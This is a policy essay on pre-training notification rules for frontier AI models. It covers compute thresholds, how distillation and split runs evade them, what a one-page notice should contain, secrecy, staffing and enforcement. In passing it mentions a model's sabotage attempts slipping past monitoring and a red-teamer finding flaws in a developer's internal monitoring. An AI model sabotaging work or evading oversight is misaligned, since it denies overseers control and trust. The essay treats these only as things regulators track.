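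Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters (another name for weights). By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed it on a widely used test of knowledge. The models that fall below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year, even as growing budgets push more models over it.

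Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Pistillo and colleagues call training compute an imprecise indicator of risk and want it to serve as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". They argue that developers can calculate the figure in advance and that outsiders can check it afterwards, for instance from the chip-hours on a cloud provider's bills. They also argue that a developer at the frontier usually cannot cut its compute much without getting a worse model.

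For notification, the threshold's defenders have the stronger argument. If the threshold catches a harmless run, the developer fills in a short form and an official spends an hour reading it. Missing a dangerous run is much more serious, so the threshold should be low. Pistillo and colleagues similarly suggest a safety buffer to allow for later improvements to a model. The criticism is much stronger when crossing the threshold also brings expensive duties, because developers of harmless models then have to pay for them too.

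The EU's difficulty is that crossing 10^25 FLOP requires a notice and also normally brings the full set of duties for models with systemic risk. Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the classification. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

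The Commission can change the threshold without a new vote on the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, and the Commission's website describes it as "currently under review". Using two thresholds would resolve much of the disagreement. The Commission could still be notified of every model above 10^25 FLOP, while the expensive duties began at a higher level. This might require an amendment, because the Act currently ties notification to those duties.

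Any compute threshold will need updating. Some experts would use effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to calculate it. A fixed review date is less elegant but more likely to work. Pistillo and colleagues cite a study that found American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so.

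### Developer size and measured capability

A law can instead cover companies above a certain size. California measures size by revenue, which misses a well-funded laboratory with few customers. Spending on computing would be a better measure. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, used the cost of the individual run. Its final version covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. At $2 per chip per hour, the invented run would cost about $139 million to reach 10^26 operations. If better chips halved the cost of each operation, it would cost about $69 million, and the bill would not have covered a run of that size. A fixed dollar threshold therefore exempts larger runs as computing gets cheaper.

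A threshold based on a company's total yearly spending on AI computing would be harder to avoid than one based on the cost of a single run, and it would also count experiments and unreleased models. Caputo observes that regulators probably already rely on knowing a few leading companies, so a spending threshold would make an informal practice explicit. But it would not identify the runs that deserve attention. A company spending $5 billion a year may start hundreds of experiments, very few of which will interest officials.

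Measured capability is the most direct indicator of a model's danger, but it is available latest. The EU's underlying test for systemic risk is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the Commission's guidelines, this level will rise over time. A moving standard keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it could release a model from the rules because competitors had overtaken it, even though the model was as dangerous as before. A fixed threshold, such as a set score on a test of help with biological weapons, would avoid this. Either standard could trigger a notice before training only if it were applied to a forecast of the model's capabilities.

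A lower compute threshold for models trained on particular subjects is a partial substitute. The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. The word "primarily" weakens this rule. Pistillo and colleagues cite an analysis showing that a general model could be trained on every known protein sequence and still be subject to the ordinary threshold of 10^26, because most of its data would be about other things.

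### Three difficult cases

Each kind of threshold has different gaps, which show up when a developer splits a run, distils a model or keeps one to itself.

| Case | Compute per run | Company's spending on computing | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run split in two | Covered only if the law adds the parts together | Covered | Covered once someone tests the finished model |
| A small model distilled from a large one | Usually missed | Covered if a large company trains it, missed if a small one does | Covered once someone tests it |
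| A model used only internally | Covered if the duty begins with training | Covered | Covered only if the law requires a test before staff use it |

Splitting the hypothetical run in two would not avoid notification, because each half would use 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still over the threshold. Splitting a run just over 10^26 might have avoided notification under the 2024 proposal, but not under the EU's or California's rules, which add the stages together. A developer could also train two separate models and combine their answers. Pistillo and colleagues report a suggestion that governments monitor compute use below the threshold to detect such schemes. The schemes resemble mergers that companies keep just under the reporting limit.

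Training split between two companies is harder to deal with. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the developer in the example published the weights of its model, which took 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and another company added 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning. That is just under a third of the original compute (about 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP), so the second company would probably not have to notify the AI Office, despite using ten times the EU's threshold. California counts compute from the original run and later changes, so its definition would probably cover the modified model.

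Distillation exposes the largest gap in compute thresholds. A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Training a small model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Running a model takes roughly a third as much compute per token as training it. If a large model with one trillion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, that would add about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is below the EU's threshold and a fortieth of what the invented run used. Yet the small model may have learned much of what the large one could do.

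A spending threshold would cover a distilled model if the same company had also trained the original. A start-up that trained its model on the outputs of a competitor's public service could fall below both the compute and the spending thresholds, and only a capability test would identify its model. The law could narrow this gap with little added burden by requiring notice of any substantial distillation from a model above the compute threshold. A start-up might not know how much compute its competitor had used, so the regulator would need to publish a list of the models above that threshold.

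Some notification rules may not cover a model that is used only inside the company, even though its compute is as easy to measure as any other model's. If the developer in the example cancelled the November release and kept the model for its own researchers, the 2024 US proposal would still have required a notice on July 15, and California would still receive its summary in the autumn. But the federal review might never begin, because it depends on a release, and in the EU the developer could dispute that it had ever owed a notice. A law meant to give early warning should therefore make the start of training trigger the duty to notify.

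## What to ask, who may see it, and what the regulator must do with it

A law that requires developers to give notice when training starts must also specify what information they provide. Three published proposals offer fairly complete lists. The lists overlap a good deal, but the proposals differ on when to collect the information and how much of it a government can safely hold.

### Three proposed lists

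Belfield lists eight things a company could share before a large run begins:

- the expected start and end dates
- the expected compute, in FLOP
- a description of the pretraining data
- the capabilities and risks the company expects
- how it will watch for surprises during training
- the cluster's location, owner, energy source and computing power
- the physical, personnel and cyber security around the run
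- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on who receives the information. Under its framework, only governments learn about training methods and upcoming runs. Governments, independent experts and other developers all learn about risks, incidents and safeguards, though developers must share their own information to receive it. The framework also covers "near misses", events that could have caused harm but did not. Some of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, so people inside at least one developer thought companies could share this much.

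*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register of frontier models that would hold only what the government needs for a stated purpose. Developers would register each model before public release, giving its size, compute, data, outline design, security standards, test results and intended uses, among other things, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The paper considers requiring registration earlier but rejects this for now, because early information is less reliable and developers train many models that they never release. It accepts that a model can do harm before release and that governments should eventually see into development. The break-in at Hugging Face makes it harder to justify waiting until release.

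The sharpest disagreement is over what companies should disclose about the computing cluster. Belfield proposes that they tell their home government where it is. McKernon and colleagues would leave out detailed hardware information, which would be of little immediate use to the government and could help saboteurs if it leaked, and ask only for total computing capacity and the name of any cloud provider. They are probably right for a register of finished models, but during a training run a cyber agency needs the cluster's location to help protect the weights. The notice should therefore include the location, and the regulator should share it with that agency and few others.

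### The decision behind each question

The notice should include an item if an official can name a decision that a surprising answer would change. Many of the proposed items meet this test, but several do not.

| Item | Decision it could change |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | When to reserve testers |
| Planned compute | Whether the law covers the run, and whether to question the forecasts |
| Training data | Which specialists to bring in |
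| Expected capabilities and risks | Which tests to run first, and which agencies to warn |
| Monitoring during training | Whether to ask for an extra test of a checkpoint |
| Cluster location and owner | Where a cyber agency offers help |
| Security measures | Whether to offer help or press for improvements |
| Testers, and their time and resources | Whether to add government testers or ask for longer tests |
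| Plans to publish the weights | How much testing must finish before release |
| Past incidents and near misses | Whether to ask for a repair before the run starts |
| Energy source | None |
| Outline design and number of parameters | None, unless the compute figure is in dispute |
| Intended uses of a general-purpose model | None |
| Monitoring after release | None until release is near |
| Tax number and legal form | None |

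Belfield includes the energy source partly because it helps people estimate emissions. That is a good reason for an energy or climate agency to ask, but an AI regulator would do nothing differently if it learned that a cluster runs on gas. A developer asked for the intended uses of a general-purpose model could list almost anything. In their appendix on cybersecurity, Kolt and colleagues suggest asking whether the developer intends the model for offensive cyber operations. That is a better question because an official would know what to do if the answer were yes.

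Their appendix also asks for a list of every software component used in the training run. If a component turned out to have a flaw, a cyber agency could use these lists to find which developers to warn. But it could just as easily announce the flaw to every developer and let each check its own list.

Other questions make sense only once staff are about to use the model. From a much longer list, Charnock and colleagues give priority to four:

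- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- how the internal model's capabilities differ from those of public models
- which safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training systems a human expert reviews, and how

The last answer is a number, so officials can easily track it from one model to the next. If the share fell from 90% to 40% between two models, an official would have good reason to ask what had replaced the reviewers. These four questions belong in an update just before internal use, when the developer can answer them from experience.

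### A one-page notice

The useful items fit on a single page. The developer would attach existing internal documents, such as the plan its executives approved, instead of writing new ones. A document written to inform colleagues is likely to be franker than one written for an official, as with the board papers in a merger filing. Reusing documents also saves work, which Charnock and colleagues took into account when designing their own list.

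A page limit matters more now that AI can write any amount of plausible text. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle, and that the remedy is to limit what comes in. Its examples include Japan's patent office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. There are too few frontier developers for the number of notices to jump like that, but each notice could become much longer.

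The table shows how an invented developer, Larkfield, might complete the notice for the hypothetical run that starts on May 1. The middle column shows a useful filing, and the right-hand column shows a box-ticking one.

| Item | Informative | Box-ticking |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Pretraining May 1 to August 1, staff access September 1, release November 1 | This year, subject to change |
| Compute | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, on 100,000 chips | More than 10^26 FLOP |
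| Data | 2% biological sequences, excluding viruses that infect people | A diverse mixture of public and licensed data |
| Forecast | The August 1 checkpoint will solve 30–50% of a named set of hacking tasks (80% confidence). The last model solved 22%. | Improved performance in many domains |
| Security | RAND level 3 now, level 4 from July 1 | Industry-leading protection |
| Testing | Two outside groups, for three weeks from August 8 | We may engage experts where appropriate |
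| Main worry | Our monitoring missed 12% of planted sabotage attempts by the last model | AI brings both risks and opportunities |
| Grounds for delaying staff access | A hacking score above 60%, or more than 5% of sabotage attempts missed | We will take appropriate measures |
| Attachments | Training plan of April 20, security review of April 3, draft test plan | A link to our published safety framework |
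| Signed by | The head of training | The policy team |

A real notice would also give the cluster's location, any plans to publish the weights, and past incidents, and would contain perhaps five forecasts instead of one. The developer would send updates if plans changed or a result fell outside its forecast range. A named officer with the power to stop the run should check the notice's accuracy with the staff responsible, then certify and sign it, which gives that officer a personal reason to read it.

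### Telling the two apart

A reader can start by asking whether each answer could turn out to be false, as Larkfield's testing dates could and "where appropriate" could not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied a similar standard when it gave one company half marks for its pledge to share information with governments and other companies, because the pledge relied on words such as "may" and "aim to". A reader can also check whether the same sentence would fit a competitor's notice or last year's, as every entry in the right-hand column would.

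The figures in an informative notice should also be consistent with one another. At 40% of their rated speed, Larkfield's 100,000 chips would need about 93 days for 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches the stated dates. An official can't do this check on the box-ticking version because it lacks the necessary figures.

Forecasts take longer to judge, but the regulator can score them. One standard method for an 80% range, with lower scores being better, is

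score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it.

If the checkpoint solves 42% of the tasks, Larkfield's range of 30–50% scores 20, while a forecast of 5–90% would score 85. If the result were 57%, Larkfield would score 90, slightly worse than the vaguer forecast, so one result proves little. Over many forecasts, a developer gets the best average score by stating the range it actually believes. With five forecasts in each notice and two runs a year, a regulator would have ten results from each developer after the first year, which is enough to notice a habit of vagueness but not to rank developers finely.

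None of this catches a notice that is precise and wrong, so the regulator also has to check some of the facts for itself.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules can encourage a box-ticking attitude, although broad principles cost more to enforce. They would start mostly with principles and close oversight, because they assume regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. The specimen notice uses both approaches. Developers give dates and compute in a fixed form, since these need little interpretation, and describe what worries them most in their own words. This open question is the easiest to answer badly, but regulators can also spot a poor answer here more easily than elsewhere in the notice.

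### Trade secrets, security details and public facts

The items in Larkfield's notice differ widely in sensitivity. The release date and the mix of training data are trade secrets that a competitor could exploit. The security entry is more dangerous, because a thief could learn from it to strike before July 1. The names of the outside testers are hardly secret, since companies usually publish them with the finished model.

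The AI Act already separates some of its audiences in this way. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes tiers in which sensitive information goes to a narrow audience under a duty of confidentiality, while the public gets a summary of the training content. Under *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the duty binds everyone involved in applying the Act and expressly covers source code. The explanatory text in *Recital 167* (European Commission) extends the protection to national security and to the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings.

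A general promise of secrecy does not deal with every danger, and each specific safeguard has a cost.

| Danger | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign intelligence service hacks the regulator | Officials read security details at the developer's office and keep only their conclusions | They cannot easily search old filings |
| An official leaks a filing or joins a competitor | A short access list, a log of every reading, and a delay before joining a developer | Recruitment becomes harder |
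| Somebody requests a filing under public-records law | An exemption in the statute, with published yearly counts | Outsiders see less of the regulator's work |
| The government uses a filing for an unrelated purpose | A list of permitted uses, and an outside inspector | A new and legitimate use has to wait |
| A filing goes to too many agencies, or too few | A named recipient for each item, under the same duty of secrecy | An agency missing from the list may miss a warning |

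Espionage deserves the most weight, because a stolen filing cannot be made secret again. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which attackers based in China compromised 22.1 million records. If that office could not protect the government's own personnel files, a small new AI regulator should assume it might lose whatever it holds. Its best protection is to hold less information. It could keep the dates and the compute figure, which would embarrass Larkfield if they leaked, and leave the security review in Larkfield's building.

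Leaks by staff are harder to prevent, because the people best able to understand a filing are often people developers would like to hire. If reviewers had to wait six months before joining a developer, a release date they had learned would lose most of its value by then. A much longer wait might deter good candidates from becoming reviewers.

Disclosure through public-records requests is the simplest problem to fix, because a new law could copy the exemptions that California and the merger agencies already have. The exemption should cover the filings but not yearly counts of them.

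Misuse by the government gets less attention. An official could pass a rival's plans to a favoured company, or time an order to punish a developer that had criticised the administration. The list of permitted uses would need to be narrow to prevent this. The 2024 US proposal was broader, and would have let officials use the answers for procurement and industrial policy as well as safety. Caputo accepts that a more capable regulator brings a risk of abuse, but thinks no regime could keep up with the technology without one. That seems right, and the risk is a reason to have an inspector from outside the agency read the access log each year.

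The law should both limit and permit sharing within government. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cyber and biosecurity agencies might each receive the information in their own field, so that no single body holds everything. The law should state that the regulator may share each item with its named recipient. California's law has no such provision for its internal-use summaries.

Companies can also claim too much secrecy. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 lets them do so with little evidence, while regulators may disclose information only where "strictly necessary", a standard the Act does not define. This argument predates the AI Office's enforcement powers by a year, so it could not draw on experience of their use. An easy precaution would be to have the developer mark which answers are secret, why, and until what date. A release date, for instance, stops being secret on the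 day of release.

### What to publish

Belfield argues for publishing some of this information before training. Schools, universities, job centres and retraining providers could prepare for a more capable model if they knew when to expect it. Outside researchers could use the compute figure to predict the model's capabilities. People could also compare companies' promises about testing, which might push companies with weaker promises to improve.

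Companies can fairly object to publication because a competitor could change its own release plans to beat theirs. Charnock and colleagues add that if a company publicly revealed a large shift of compute towards internal research, its rivals might feel pressure to do the same. Publication could then speed up the work the regulator was trying to watch.

Delaying publication would address most of these concerns. On the day of release, the regulator could publish the testers' names and how long they had to test the model. It could publish the forecasts and their scores a year later. Job centres would lose their early warning, although a yearly summary of how many large runs were under way would give them some of it without identifying anyone.

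Training data needs separate treatment. Belfield notes an allegation that companies keep their datasets secret partly because openness could expose scraped copyrighted material and help people sue. The regulator needs to know whether the data include virus sequences, but it can avoid the copyright dispute by leaving the question of which novels were used to the courts.

### How many people it takes

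Suppose the regulator receives 20 notices a year and each needs three reviewers for four weeks. One reviewer might understand training, another security, and the third whichever danger seems most relevant. They would spend most of their time reading the attached documents and questioning the developer.

20 × 3 × 4 = 240 reviewer-weeks

240 ÷ 44 ≈ 5.5 full-time staff

The 44 weeks allow for leave, illness and training. If each run also produced three updates, each taking one person two days, that would add 24 weeks and bring the total to exactly six staff. At an invented figure of $300,000 each, they would cost $1.8 million a year. Larkfield's pretraining alone would cost about $440 million at $2 per chip per hour.

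Six people can handle only two new notices at a time. If three arrived together, the third might wait four weeks, by which time Larkfield's cluster would have performed almost 10^26 FLOP. The regulator would need to be able to borrow a few people from a testing body at busy times.

Larger staffing proposals cover much more than reading notices, including testing models and enforcing the law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a proposal for 100 full-time staff in the AI Office's safety unit, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain for at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The unit now has roughly 40 staff, so six reviewers would be about 15% of it. The AI Office could manage a notice like Larkfield's now, but it would have to take people off other work. Stan reports that in May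 2026 five members of the European Parliament warned that the office's resources were not keeping pace with its tasks.

A regulator may find it harder to recruit the right six people than to pay them. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from September 2025, Britain's AI testing institute started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two of the AI Office's staff had moved there that year. The institute's chair credited its freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy. A regulator that takes nine months to fill a post will lose candidates to developers, however much it pays.

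Contractors could fill some gaps, but McKernon and colleagues want the government to do most of the work itself so that officials learn from it. They cite the US aviation regulator, which let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft. Investigators later blamed crashes on shortcomings in that certification.

### From reading to acting

A reviewer's expertise is of little use if they cannot ask about a problem they spot. The AI Office now has the power to ask, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out, but Cal OES does not. If a regulator could ask follow-up questions, even the box-ticking notice could become useful, though this would add a few weeks.

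The regulator should have a deadline too. The rules could require it to send questions or say it has none within two weeks of a filing, and to finish its review within four. If Larkfield filed on April 20, it would hear by May 4 and have a final answer by May 18, 17 days into pretraining. A missed deadline should not stop the run, because the developer is not at fault. It should not count as approval either, because nobody has examined the plan. The regulator should have to publish how often it was late.

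Spot checks could catch notices that are precise but wrong. Belfield proposes that auditors receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, and that inspectors check those reports against what they find there. Larkfield's plan implies about 220 million chip-hours of pretraining. If the cluster's records showed 300 million, the chips might have run slowly, or the training run might have been much larger than Larkfield stated. A reviewer could ask for the logs that would show which explanation is right.

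The regulator could check only a sample of the notices. If it picked 5 of the 20 at random each year, a developer that filed two false notices a year would have a 45% chance of having at least one checked in a given year, and a 69% chance over two years. Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later be used to expose them, but the government's allegations against KKR are a reason to be less confident of this.

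Honest developers also miss things. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have included these in a notice because it did not know about them. A regulator that can send a skilled person for three weeks will learn things it could not learn from a notice.

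Finally, the regulator should drop questions whose answers nobody uses. Reviewers could record beside each answer whether it had led to a follow-up question, a test, a warning or some other action. After two years and 40 notices, the regulator could review any question whose answers had led to none. The record would also supply the evidence of benefit that a court found missing when the FTC lengthened its merger form.

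The regulator should not automatically delete questions whose answers have gone unused. An answer that matters in 2% of filings has a 45% chance of never mattering in 40 filings (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). The cluster's location, for example, might go unused for years and then be essential if somebody attacks the cluster. The record of which answers were used is most helpful for judging questions whose purpose was doubtful from the start.

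### Liability, false assurance and informal contact

Developers' lawyers will object that a candid notice creates evidence for a lawsuit. If Larkfield writes that its monitoring missed 12% of sabotage attempts, and the new model later causes harm, a plaintiff will quote that sentence. Kolt and colleagues take this seriously and add that a duty to disclose test results could discourage some developers from testing rigorously. They suggest protecting companies from liability arising from their reports through a safe harbour rule, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation.

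The protection should be narrow. It could prevent a court from treating the notice as an admission of fault, as FDA's rule on drug safety reports already does. It should not cover false statements or hide the underlying test from people the model has harmed. Larkfield would still face some legal risk, because the 12% figure would remain in its records. But it would have faced that risk without the notice, unless it had chosen not to run the test. To remove that option, the law would have to require a few basic tests.

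Another objection is that a filing can make people feel safer than they are. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge the danger of "safety-washing", in which the public trusts a model because it has passed weak tests. Yet they also want registered models to carry a certificate and a visible symbol, so that business customers can check that a model is on the register. Many customers would probably take the symbol as approval. A searchable list would let them check with less risk, especially if each entry stated that the government had not judged the model safe. Officials need the same reminder, since a notice with nothing alarming in it may only mean that the developer has not looked very hard for problems.

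The last objection is that informal contact already works, and there is some evidence for this. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their safeguards, and that the weaknesses the testers found helped the companies improve those safeguards. Mätzler, who represents AI companies in their dealings with the AI Office, describes the office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. Informal contact is also faster than filing a form, and engineers may say things on a call that a lawyer would remove from a letter.

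But informal contact works only while the company wants it to. Stan reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Brando Benifei complained that Europe learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog. His complaint concerned OpenAI, one of the companies that had cooperated with government testers. Officials also change jobs, and what they learned by telephone is often lost when they leave. A one-page notice would give the regulator the same minimum information from every developer and a written record to compare with the next training run. Both sides could still discuss everything else by telephone.
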